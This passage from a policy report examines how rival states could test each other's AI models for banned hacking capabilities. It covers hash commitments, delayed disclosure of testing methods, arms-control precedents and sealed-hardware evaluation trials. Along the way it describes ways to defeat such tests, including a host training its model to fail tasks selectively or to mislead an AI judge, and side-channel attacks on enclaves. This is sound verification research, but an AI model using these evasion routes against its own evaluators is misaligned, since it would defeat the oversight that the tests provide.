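A host that finds the test too intrusive refuses openly during the negotiations, but a tester that doesn't want to reveal its best methods may sign anyway and use weaker ones. The host's model then passes, and the public in both countries believes that a skilled team searched it thoroughly, because only the testers know that they held back.

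According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when the limited weapon is close to other secrets, as when a factory makes both banned and permitted missiles. Elicitation methods have this problem because a state's testers, its companies' engineers and its military hackers can all use the same scaffold. Showing it to a rival therefore reveals something about all three.

If two equally skilled states take turns as tester, their losses partly cancel, because each also learns the other's methods. But both states' models then become more capable, which the agreement was meant to limit.

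Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to monitoring the computing that states use to train AI. He expects a cycle in which a state that fears spying restricts the data it provides, which raises doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to demand closer inspection, which renews the fear of spying. He also warns that a state must consider what its rival could infer later by analyzing stored data with better AI. The same applies to test logs, since a host that can't see why a prompt worked today may find out from the same log in two years.

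### How long the methods would stay secret anyway

A tester that shows a method loses only the time the method would otherwise have stayed secret. If the chance that the rival discovers or reads about it is the same every month, the expected wait in months is one divided by that chance. At 20% a month the tester gives up about five months of advantage, and at 5% about twenty. So the case against adaptive testing depends heavily on how fast methods spread, which nobody seems to have measured directly. Four cases offer rough proxies.

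- **Absorption:** Researchers published the "think step by step" instruction in 2022. By 2025, according to Bucknall and colleagues, it was part of the standing instructions of some reasoning models. This shows how developers take up a public method, which anyone could have used from the first day.
- **Rediscovery:** Palisade Research needed only weeks and ordinary methods to beat a specially built scaffold on the InterCode-CTF hacking exercises (section 3). Outsiders can evidently catch up fast, at least on easy public exercises and with help from newer models.
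- **Publication:** ARC Prize was running a harness with OpenAI's context management two months after OpenAI described its better settings for ARC-AGI-3. But OpenAI volunteered the information.
- **Overall lag:** CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind comparable American models. That gap also reflects chips, data and money, so methods alone could spread faster or slower.

In all four cases, somebody chose to publish the methods or results. A method that a government had kept secret for five years would not appear in a list like this, so the list probably makes methods seem to spread faster than they do.

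The methods that an adaptive test gives away are also unlikely to be ones that spread quickly. Both states can put published methods in the fixed battery, so improvising adds value largely through methods that are not yet public. In AISI's safeguard tests, for example, a publicly known weakness worked within minutes, while finding a new technique took hours. The tester therefore loses little by showing a running list of machines, which the host's engineers would soon think of themselves, but it could lose a lot by showing a new way of training a model to break into networks.

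Another argument for showing the methods is that a host that knows them can help improve the test. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023 after ARC, the group now called METR, audited one of its models. After reading the final report, the company thought it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne answer that giving evaluators more access and information would bring many of the same benefits. Anthropic had commercial and scientific reasons to want a good audit, whereas the host of a red-line test would usually prefer that the testers find nothing.

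### When a warning helps the tester

Sometimes the tester wants its rival to know what it found. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

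A dangerous AI model can pose a similar shared risk. If the host's model helped a terrorist make a pathogen, the disease might reach the tester's country too. The tester would therefore benefit if the host learned of the danger early, added safeguards and guarded the weights more closely. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could already make workable agreements to share knowledge of AI risks, provided the state sharing the knowledge can tolerate the chance that it will be misused.

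It is less clear that a tester gains by warning a host about hacking. A host that learns its model can break into a company network unaided may welcome the news and give the model to its military, along with the tester's scaffold, which would show the military how to use the model as a weapon. A warning therefore seems much more likely to help the tester when the danger comes from terrorists or accidents than when it comes from the host's own armed forces.

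Daley argues that rivals may both value early warning if neither expects a small lead to last and if a sudden scramble to catch up would hurt them more than secrecy would help them. A state that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to warn anyone. Daley is discussing advance notice of large training runs, which would not reveal elicitation methods. A warning based on a test result could reveal them, so it is harder to justify.

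The tester could try to reveal less by reporting the score and keeping the method secret. The host would have little reason to believe such a report, as section 1 explained, and would probably ask to see the runs. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, argue that states often want to reveal that others have broken international rules but hold back for fear of exposing their intelligence sources and methods. They studied nuclear intelligence, but a tester that found a breach with its best scaffold would face the same choice between exposing its method and staying silent. If it stayed silent, the host could go on breaking the agreement.

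Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations that can protect such intelligence can ease the problem by acting on it without publishing it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, sees risks in this for both the intelligence agencies and the inspecting bodies, but considers it critical to effective verification. For AI, Daley suggests a panel that both sides trust, which would protect the methods and release only the conclusions.

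Such a panel would have to withstand both governments' intelligence services. Any host has reason to doubt that a panel could, because American antennas were hidden in UNSCOM's relay stations. A tester would worry just as much that a panel member might report the tester's methods to the host. Even with a trustworthy panel, a host that had to withdraw an expensive model would want to see how the testers had broken it. The tester could promise to show the method once the result was final (section 6), but doing so would still spoil it for later tests.

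## Disclosing test methods only after they have been used

A tester could keep its method secret during the test and show it to the host later, when the host would gain less from it. The host would then need a way to check that this method produced the score. A cryptographic commitment, a short code that locks in the tester's choice of method without revealing it, partly solves this problem. The case for using commitments in tests between rivals rests on reasoning, software researchers' use of them for a similar purpose, and treaties under which rivals shared missile-test data.

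### How a tester commits to a secret method

A commitment usually relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to find two files with the same hash.

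1. The host computes a hash of the model's weights and gives it to the tester.
2. The tester writes its method in a file, with the exact prompts, the scaffold's code, any fine-tuning examples, the number of attempts and the computing budget.
3. The tester adds a long random number to the file, computes the hash of the whole and gives that hash to the host.
4. The tester runs the method on the model and announces the score.
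5. On an agreed date, the tester hands over the file and the random number. The host computes the hash again and checks that it matches.
6. The host reruns the method, with the tester's staff watching, on the model whose weights match the hash from step 1.

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), on certifying private AI models, writes a commitment as *c* = Commit(*m*; *ρ*), where *m* is the message and *ρ* is a random number. The commitment must be hiding, so that *c* leaks nothing about *m*, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly open the same *c* to two different messages.

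The random number matters most when the method is short. If the tester's secret is a single sentence added to the prompt, then without the random number the host could hash ten million likely sentences on a laptop in a minute or so and look for a match. With a 256-bit random number, the host would also have to guess that number from about 10^77 possibilities.

The host must commit to a hash of its model before the tester discloses its method. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification process in which the model's owner sees the audit data before committing to the model. A host that likewise saw the tester's method first could retrain its model against that method and then commit to the retrained version.

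Software researchers already use commitments to delay disclosure. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported that a new Anthropic model had found what they believed were thousands of serious flaws in other people's software. Over 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, and publishing the details would have helped attackers, so the team published hashes of some of its reports instead. It promised to replace each hash with the report within 135 days of telling the software's maintainers about the flaw.

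By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger (2026) held 7,349 hashes. For each flaw, the ledger first lists only the hash and a date. It adds the severity once the maintainers have the report, and the project's name and the type of flaw when the waiting period ends. This shows that the bookkeeping works for thousands of secrets at once. It is weaker evidence about how this would work in a dispute between rivals, because software maintainers have little reason to accuse Anthropic of inventing its findings afterwards.

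A single hash works if the tester finishes its method before the test begins, but an adaptive tester keeps changing its method. It could commit again before every round by hashing a description of the new change together with the previous round's hash. In the invented log from section 4, the host would receive five hashes. When the tester later revealed the descriptions, the host could check that the running list of machines came before the search tool and that the tester had not left out a failed round. During the test, the host would learn the number and timing of the rounds but not their content.

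There seems to be no published proposal to disclose a tester's methods this way in AI evaluations, though one could easily have been missed. In the closest proposals, the developer makes the commitments. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) suggests that AI companies commit to facts about their models, such as the set of training data, without revealing them. For the weight check described in section 2, Scher and Thiergart propose hashing the weights and the code that runs the model. They thought this was one to four years from being feasible.

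### What a matching hash proves

When the hash matches, the host knows that the tester wrote the file before the run and has not altered it since. In the terms of *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, the message did not depend on information that came out later. So once a tester that planned 300 attempts per task sees the score and learns that the host will object, it cannot claim it had planned ten.

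The hash does not show what the file contains. Carlini and colleagues admit that their own files "could be empty". A rival tester could commit to an empty file to frighten the host into caution. It could also commit to a file that contains only "careful prompting and several retries", which would match its hash but would not let the host reproduce the result. The agreement would have to list what each file must contain and cancel any verdict based on an incomplete file.

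The hash also does not show that the tester used the method in the file. A tester could commit to a harmless method, run a different one and later reveal the harmless one. To rule this out, the two states need a record of the model's inputs. The host must not be able to read this record during the run, and the tester must not be able to edit it afterwards. Section 7 covers ways to keep such a record.

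The file does not show whether the tester held back its best method, so a pass would still be only a lower bound (section 3), though a higher one than the fixed battery gives.

A tester could also cheat by committing to twenty methods, including some that broke the rules, and opening only those that made its verdict look fair. Anthropic's ledger partly addresses this by keeping the hash and date of each withdrawn commitment and marking it as withdrawn. Rival states could number every hash and require the tester to account for each one. They should be stricter about dates than Anthropic, which takes its commitment dates from its own records, so a date can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. A tester can avoid this problem by handing each hash to the host in person and getting a signed receipt.

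### Who can assure the host that a secret method is safe

Before the run, the host has to consider its own security as well as the tester's honesty. The tester's scaffold would run alongside the host's model weights and could copy them out, plant a backdoor in the host's systems or direct the model to attack the host's network. Disclosing the methods on the agreed date would show the host how such an attack was carried out, but too late to prevent it.

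The host can get most of the assurance it needs by isolating the test. It could put a copy of the model on machines with no outside connection, let out only the result and wipe the machines afterwards. A result of 40 passes and failures contains 40 bits of information, while the weights of a large model run to trillions of bits, so no method could leak the weights through the score. But the transcripts, which section 4 estimated at a billion tokens for one test, could carry about two gigabytes, enough for many of the host's secrets and a small part of the weights. The host would therefore want to keep the transcripts sealed until the tester disclosed the method. Isolation also leaves the tester's secret file on the host's machines, so the tester would need protection too.

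The two states could also split the method, so that the host inspects the code that runs commands and moves files, and only the prompts and worked examples stay secret. The START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union cut their long-range nuclear weapons, offers a precedent for inspecting visitors' tools. Under its *Protocol on Telemetric Information*, a team coming to install equipment had to list its tools at least 30 days ahead. The receiving side could examine them, and could also object to individual team members within 15 days. But those visitors were installing machines for playing tapes and had no need to hide how they worked. A secret prompt might also steer a model with strong hacking skills towards the host's own network, so splitting the method adds to isolation but can't replace it.

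A third country's experts could read the whole method and certify only that it does not copy weights, open connections or damage anything. They would not have to judge how good the method is, so two or three people might be enough. But both governments could try to recruit them, as with the panel in section 5, until the method was disclosed. The host would probably prefer isolation, which does not depend on anyone's loyalty, and the tester would accept reviewers only if it had helped to choose them.

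### When a secret method is worth using

A secret method helps the tester only when it changes the verdict, but if the tester must always disclose it, the tester pays for it every time. The following rule is a simple model devised for illustration, and nobody has tested it. The tester should use the method only if

*q* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *L*

Here *q* is the chance that the method changes the verdict, and *D* is the value of catching a breach. *L* is the loss if the rival learns the method from the test, and *p* is the chance that the rival has the method anyway by the disclosure date. The right side contains 1 − *p* because the tester loses nothing by revealing a method the rival already has.

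Suppose *q* is 5%, and *D* is 100 and *L* is 20 in the same unit. The expected gain is 5. If *p*, the chance that the rival already has the method, is 50%, the expected loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10, and the tester withholds the method. If a longer delay raises *p* to 80%, the expected loss falls to 4 and the method is worth using. The expected gain and loss are equal at *p* = 75%.

How long the tester must wait for this depends on how fast the rival finds or reads about such methods. The table assumes that *p* is 50% on the day of the test, and that a rival without the method has a constant chance of getting it each month after that.

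| Chance per month that the rival gets the method | Delay until *p* reaches 75% | Delay until *p* reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.1 months | 4.1 months |
| 10% | 6.6 months | 8.7 months |
| 5% | 13.5 months | 17.9 months |
| 2% | 34.3 months | 45.4 months |

In the bottom row, the tester would disclose its method long after newer models had replaced the one it tested. The lower rows are probably the relevant ones, because the methods a tester wants to hide are those that spread slowly (section 5).

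Methods also lose value with age, which shortens the wait before disclosure. If *L* halves every year, the break-even delay in the 5% row falls from 13.5 months to about 6.4. However, delayed disclosure is of little use unless the tester conceals the method well during the run. Suppose the tester plans to disclose when *p* reaches 80%, but the host may read the method during the run, when *p* is still 50%. If the chance of such a leak exceeds one in six, the expected loss rises above 5 and the tester is better off withholding the method.

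The model leaves out deterrence, which may be the main benefit of secret methods. A host that expects unfamiliar methods has a reason to keep its AI models well short of the red line. Breaches then become rare, *q* falls, and a tester following the formula would stop using secret methods. The host would notice, and the deterrent would weaken. A tester that counts only the breaches it catches will therefore use secret methods too rarely.

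### What missile tests and software flaws suggest about the delay

Under START, the two sides shared telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a flight test. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, they had to broadcast it without encryption, with narrow exceptions, and afterwards exchange tapes of it along with the data needed to interpret them. The amended protocol required this exchange within 65 days of each flight test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched missile. Encryption was allowed only for retired types of missile and for at most two flights a year of one current type, and even then only for the front section after it had separated.

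The rival could record the broadcast during the flight, so the 65 days did not serve to make secret data less valuable before it was shared. START is more useful for its rules that let each side check what the other later disclosed. Within 120 days of signing the treaty, each side had to show the other how to play its tapes. It also had to demonstrate any new equipment at least 30 days before the first flight that used it. If a tape was incomplete or of poor quality, the recipient could complain, and the other side then had to explain the fault or send a better copy. One published text allows 30 days for this, while the U.S. Department of State's *Telemetry Protocol*, revised in May 2002, allows 45.

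Two states testing AI models could copy the demonstrations by rehearsing with a harmless method. They would commit to the method, run it, reveal it and see whether the host could rerun it from the file alone. They could also copy the START rule, described in the U.S. Department of State's *Releasability of Telemetric Information*, that neither side could publish the other's data without agreement. A method for drawing hacking skill out of a model should be shared only with the host, because criminals could use it on other models.

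The software industry delays public disclosure for a different purpose. Someone who finds a flaw normally tells the software's maker at once and the public later, so that the company has time to repair it. In an AI test, the host is in the company's position but would learn the method last. Disclosure would not let the host fix anything either, because the agreement forbids the model's capability itself.

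Software disclosure is a better guide to how the chance of rediscovery should set the length of the delay. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws, used to give companies 90 days to fix a flaw and another 30 for the fix to reach users. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team has dropped the extra 30 days and will cut the remaining period to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. One reason is that AI makes someone else more likely to find the same flaw during the wait. The team will not adjust the date for a flaw's severity, since severity does not change how likely attackers are to find it. It has also stopped most case-by-case negotiation with companies because it was unmanageable. Rival states would have even more reason to fix the date in advance, because otherwise each would negotiate it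 knowing whom the verdict favoured.

Other evidence suggests that rediscovery is speeding up, but it is hard to turn into a value for *p*. Google's *Expanding Transparency* records 15 times as many duplicate flaw reports as in 2023. People may be finding the same flaws more often, or AI tools may just be sending in far more reports of every kind.

A rival can use a method almost as soon as it is public. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google researchers saw one group of attackers exploit a flaw found by an AI agent within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within seven. But the researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Most disclosed elicitation methods may be equally harmless, and a tester may overestimate *L* out of pride in its own work. The comparison has limits, though,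 because a rival state would study every method it received.

The American government's rules for software flaws unknown to the maker are the closest parallel to the tester's choice. The government can keep such a flaw for hacking or tell the maker. Healey and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, recall that the National Security Agency's own hackers wanted to tell the makers about some flaws because they were so dangerous. Officials from several agencies now decide such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under its 2017 charter, they must weigh, among other things, how likely others are to find the flaw, and must reconsider each year any flaw they keep. This is close to estimating *p* and then updating it. But the government can keep a flaw secret indefinitely by renewing the decision each year, which no host would accept from a tester. Healey and Daniel argue that the procedure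 must change because AI is finding so many flaws.

In 2026 the White House also set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes several agencies working there with AI developers to check reports of flaws found by AI, remove duplicates and pass them on for repair. Removing duplicates reveals when two people have found the same flaw. A neutral body that held the secret methods of both rival states could similarly identify any method both had discovered and release it, since neither would lose by it. But it would have to withstand the same spying as the panel in section 5, and it would hold more secrets worth stealing.

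### How the host could contest a verdict sooner

A long delay in disclosure is hard on a host that receives a bad verdict. Suppose the model solves 15 of the 40 tasks under the fixed battery and 22 under a secret method, and the trigger is 20. The host has to withhold an expensive model because of a test it can't examine. If it waits 18 months to learn the method and then wins its appeal, the model may no longer be worth releasing. If the verdict instead takes effect only after disclosure, a dangerous model may stay in use for those 18 months.

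The two states can avoid much of this problem by disclosing a method to the host within weeks if it changes the verdict and keeping it secret for longer if it doesn't. The tester loses little under this rule, because the verdict changes only 5% of the time in the worked example, and when it does, the tester has caught a breach worth 100. The table compares the expected loss under several rules with the expected gain of 5. It assumes that *p* is 50% soon after the test and that nothing leaks during the run.

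| Disclosure rule | Expected loss to the tester | Worth using the method? |
|---|---|---|
| Every method soon after the test | 10 | No |
| Every method once *p* reaches 80% | 4 | Yes |
| Methods that changed the verdict soon, the rest once *p* reaches 80% | 4.3 | Yes |
| Methods that changed the verdict soon, plus one in ten of the rest | 1.45 | Yes |
| Only methods that changed the verdict, soon | 0.5 | Yes |

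The last rule burdens the tester least, but the host could not learn what had run alongside its weights in the tests it passed. The tester could also submit empty files for years and pretend that they contained test methods. Disclosing one in ten of the remaining methods would guard against both problems with a modest burden on the tester, provided that the states chose them by lot.

New START, the successor to START, gave the disclosing side a say in what to share. The United States and Russia signed it in April 2010, after talks in which Russia objected to continued sharing of telemetry. Under the annex published by the U.S. Department of Defense, the two sides exchanged data only on a number of launches agreed by a joint commission. A state could use any means to block access to the signal from a launch it did not intend to share. The Daily Signal, a conservative American outlet, predicted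 that Russia would hand over data from its ageing missiles and withhold data from tests of new ones. This was a critic's forecast, not a finding, but an AI tester with the same freedom would have an obvious reason to disclose its oldest methods.

The host also needs to hear quickly that the tester used a secret method. In 2025 Project Zero began a trial of early announcements (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but not what the flaw is. A tester could likewise tell the host within a week which tasks the secret method had solved and when the file would arrive. The host could prepare its rerun while it waited.

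A rerun may give a different score even if the tester was honest. If the model had an independent 55% chance of solving each of the 40 tasks, it would solve 22 on average, but fewer than 20 in about one rerun in five. As with the stopping rule in section 2, the states should agree on the number of reruns before the tester opens the file, and count the original run with the reruns.

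## Hiding the tester's methods and the model's weights from each other during the test

Delayed disclosure works only if the host can't read the tester's method during the test, but on an ordinary computer it can. The host also worries that the tester's software will copy the model's weights. Confidential computing might protect both sides by running software in a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read. So far, only organisations on friendly terms have tried it for AI tests.

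### How a sealed machine works

Engineers call the sealed part an enclave. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each such chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements about the software it is running. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Trask and colleagues describe how a model's owner and an evaluator, here the host and the tester, can build a test on these features.

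1. One side starts the enclave. The chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so somebody who opened the computer and copied its memory would get scrambled data.
2. The chip computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. It signs the list of hashes together with a random number that each side has just supplied, which stops anyone from passing off an old list as a new one. The signed list is called an attestation.
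3. Each side builds the same software from its public source code and checks that the hashes match. If they don't, it sends nothing.
4. The host sends its weights and the tester sends its prompts and scaffold, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. Both sides approve the code that will run. Either may black out parts of its own code, provided that those parts use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
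6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down. The temporary key disappears with it.

The enclave's operating system has no screen, keyboard or remote login, so the operator can't go in and change the program after step 2.

Attestation can also show that the tester ran the method it had committed to, which a hash alone cannot do. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype in which the chip signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions to the result. A host that later received the tester's file could hash it and compare the result with the hash in the signed statement.

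The transcripts could also stay sealed until disclosure. *Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes encrypting records with a key that only the enclave holds, so the side storing the records can't read them. But the key works only on the chip that created it. Two states that agreed on an 18-month delay would have to keep that one machine intact throughout, and the state holding it could claim it had broken down.

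### The trials so far

Anthropic, the UK institute and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computing, ran the first trial in 2024. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions, so no real secrets were at risk. The enclave ran on one Nvidia H100 graphics chip in Microsoft's cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on a call, including only 71 seconds for moving files and computing. Either party could refuse any computation, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). The evaluator could see the model's architecture, which the host of a real test would want to hide.

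Weak sealed hardware made the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues slow and expensive. It used Amazon enclaves that run on ordinary processors, with no graphics chip. To fit the model into memory, the team used a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, stored at low precision. They tested it on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Running the model cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip. At 1.84 tokens per second, one machine would need about 17 years to produce the billion tokens estimated in section 4 for a 40-task test.

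The sealed version scored 51.4% on general knowledge questions, compared with 58.9% for the full-precision model on a graphics chip. Most of the loss came from shrinking the model to fit in the enclave. A host could therefore lower its own score by insisting on hardware too small for the full model and justifying the choice as a security measure. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version on suitable graphics chips to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary computing.

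In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides. Its partners, according to Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, were OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, MLCommons and AVERI. MLCommons maintains a safety test called AILuminate, and AVERI is a non-profit that works on auditing AI developers. The trial tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest model in its family. AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate's reserve, which no model had processed, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyber-attacks and self-harm. The Singapore institute ran a separate private set on harmful content in Singapore's context. The enclave used one H100 chip in Google's own cloud.

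Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers to its prompts, and it then gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a score, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out, so the trial is evidence about the procedure but not about the model's performance.

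Trask and colleagues disclose several gaps in their technical report. The engineers could not rebuild the model from open-source parts in the time they had, so AVERI accepted some code that it could not inspect. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation. AVERI had good reason to accept these gaps from a partner, but a rival host in Google's position would own the building, some of the uninspected code and the service that signs and verifies the attestation.

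The report puts the loss of computing speed below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia's measurements, not from the pilot. Most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. The pilot also ran on one chip, whereas the largest models need many.

A trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, suggests that a model's size may not be the main obstacle. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that the trial ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, in an enclave across eight Nvidia H200 chips. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the platform, so they have an interest in good results. Letting evaluators read the model's internal activity as it worked slowed it by 33 to 38%, compared with 5 to 7% for ordinary use. Most of the extra delay came from the reading tool, which made the main processor send instructions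 to the graphics chips in many small steps over an encrypted link. A tester could accept this delay, which would extend an eight-hour run to about eleven hours.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal from the machine-learning conference ICML, addresses access to a model's internal activity. Evaluators want to look inside a model for suppressed abilities, as the examiners in section 4's auditing game did, while developers fear for their trade secrets. The paper proposes an enclave with a standard interface that releases signals about the model's computations without its weights, and a checkpoint that limits how much can leave. It describes three layouts that divide trust between the parties differently. According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for use, but someone still has to build and test the interface.

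The US government institute CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined on tests that keep models and benchmarks confidential, according to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

### Whether a tester could adapt inside the enclave

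None of the published accounts of these trials describes adaptive testing or fine-tuning. The evaluators prepared their prompts or questions beforehand, so the trials were closer to a fixed battery with hidden contents. Both sides trust an enclave because its software stays the same after they have checked it, but an adaptive tester wants to keep changing it.

How much this matters depends on what the tester changes. The two states could let the tester load new prompts freely, since prompts are data, but a new scaffold is code, which the host would have to approve under the procedure above. At the 2024 trial's pace of 28 minutes per approval, a tester who tried a hundred new scaffolds would spend about 47 hours waiting, and a host that wanted to use up the testing time could take longer over each one.

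Blacking out secret code would help less here than in the DeepMind design. The agreed list of operations suits the code that runs a model, which is mostly arithmetic on large tables of numbers. A hacking scaffold has to run whatever commands the model writes, connect to other machines and move files, which the list is meant to forbid. The states would do better to put the whole mock network inside the sealed system and let the scaffold run there without those restrictions. Schnabl and colleagues already confine the test code so that a hostile program can't interfere with the rest of the enclave, but they tested question answering, not break-ins.

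Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make hacking tests safer, because the machine would halt if a model tried to alter its own scaffold. It would also halt if the tester improved the scaffold partway through the test, unless the agreement allowed a fresh attestation for each change.

An enclave would help most with fine-tuning, because the host would otherwise see every training example (section 5). The tester could load its examples and the host could load its weights and training code, without either seeing what the other had supplied. Schnabl and colleagues say their design could accommodate fine-tuning, but leave it for later work. The agreement would also have to require the enclave to destroy the tuned weights afterwards. Otherwise the host would be left with a better hacking model, trained on the tester's examples.

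The tester could also put an AI agent in the enclave to read the failed runs, rewrite the prompts and release only the final score. Wei and colleagues' self-improving hacking agent (section 3) shows that software can do some of this work without a person. But the tester would have to give the agent its best ideas in advance, and could not notice something odd in a transcript and follow it up, which is a large part of what skilled human testers contribute.

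### What may leave the enclave

The rule about what may leave matters as much as the seal. The table shows four versions for the 40-task test.

| What leaves | What the tester can do with it | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no: did the model reach the trigger? | Report a verdict | The tester learns almost nothing else about the model |
| Pass or fail on each task | See which tasks failed, but not why | The tester gets 40 bits about the model |
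| Full transcripts, to the tester only | Diagnose failures and adapt | The tester gets up to two gigabytes of the model's output |
| Full transcripts, to both | Diagnose failures and adapt | The host also reads the tester's methods |

AVERI's run used the third version, which suited it because its staff had to grade the answers. A rival host would resist handing over so much of its model's output. The first version protects the host best, but a human tester can't improve anything under it. A short program that both sides have read can enforce the first version. *Auditor in a box* points out that such a filter limits each run to one bit, whatever happens inside.

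Some information can leak despite the rule. The host could train its model to fail particular tasks whenever it recognises a particular kind of scaffold, then learn from the list of passes and failures which kind the tester used. Giving the host only the total score would leave less room for this, because a number from 0 to 40 carries fewer than six bits. A host that runs the building can also see how long the test lasted and how much electricity it used, and from that estimate the tester's budget. Running every test for the same length of time would hide this but waste computing. In large tests, the timing of messages between chips could also reveal how the host's model works, as Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn.

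A host that can't see the prompts also can't easily tell whether the tester broke the rules. The two sides could partly solve this by agreeing on a program that runs the secret method inside it and caps the attempts, tokens and training examples. The host would then know that the tester had kept to those limits without seeing the method.

For other disputes, *Auditor in a box* proposes an appeal inside the enclave. The accused party submits new evidence or a second question, and the enclave evaluates it under instructions that both sides have signed. A host that suspected its model of finding a leaked answer file could ask the yes-or-no question of whether the model had opened any file outside the mock network. The proposal's claim that this can resolve basically any dispute is too hopeful for a test between rivals. That holds only if a wrongly accused party knows what would clear it, and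 this host has not seen the task attempt that counted against its model. The host could win some arguments about cheating this way, but it would have to wait for disclosure to argue that the method was unfair.

The same design uses an AI model as judge. If the judge is an open model, the host can practise on a copy beforehand until its own model writes answers that mislead the judge. Choosing the judge at random from several models just before the test would make this harder. Tasks that a program can score, such as copying a marked file, avoid the problem.

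### Whose chips and whose building

An enclave replaces trust in the other side with trust in the chip maker. Trask and colleagues say the guarantee holds so long as the cloud operator and the manufacturer don't collude against the user. That was a reasonable assumption for AVERI and Google. But the graphics chips, processors and enclaves in all four trials came from American companies, so a Chinese host using the same hardware would have to load its weights into a machine whose maker the American government could pressure. An American host asked to use Chinese chips would object for the same reason.

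The lowest layer of the enclave's software is closed, so everyone has to take it on trust. Trask and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that this layer is identical on every machine, because an operator then has no way to target one victim. That should reassure a company that distrusts its cloud provider, but it helps a state much less, because a government that knew of a weakness in every chip would not need to target anyone.

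Like the chip's maker, the host is a danger. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on enclaves, including some that read secrets from side effects of the computation and some that make the chip misidentify which part of memory it is using. A host that keeps the machine in its own building can try such attacks for as long as it likes.

The states could run the test on two makes of chip, one from each country, so that each could rely on the result from the chip it trusts. But Schnabl and colleagues note that a single broken enclave is enough to leak the secrets. Suppose the host has an independent 10% chance of breaking each machine. It would then have only a 1% chance of being able to fake a matching result on both, but a 19% chance of reading the tester's method. In section 6's example, the tester should withhold a method if the chance of a leak exceeds one in six (about 17%), so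 it could use the method on one machine but not on both.

*TRUCE* (2024), a study of private testing, compares enclaves with the simpler option of a third party that everyone trusts to hold both the model and the questions. Rival states would struggle to agree on such a party, but they could combine the two ideas by putting the enclave in a third country. Neither state could then tamper with the machine at leisure. Whoever launches an enclave can also switch it off, so a neutral site would remove the tested state's chance to stage a power cut if it expected a bad score. The tested state would have to send its encrypted weights abroad, though, and both states' intelligence services would probably target the site.

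Joint inspection deals with tampering between the factory and the test. The two states could buy 200 chips on the open market, take 100 apart, and draw 8 of the rest by lot for the test. If somebody had altered one chip, it would have a 4% chance of escaping inspection and ending up in the test. Altering more chips would not raise the chance of getting one into the test undetected. This assumes that inspectors can recognise an altered chip. Joint inspection does nothing about a weakness that the maker designed into all 200.

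Only hardware that both states helped design would meet that objection. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a device for AI chips that could guarantee to each party that the other learns only the result, and confirm that the test ran on the right model. Nobody has built one that rival states have examined and accepted. *Auditor in a box*, whose prototype runs in a commercial enclave, cautions that a US-China version would need much more careful thought about weaknesses in hardware and software.

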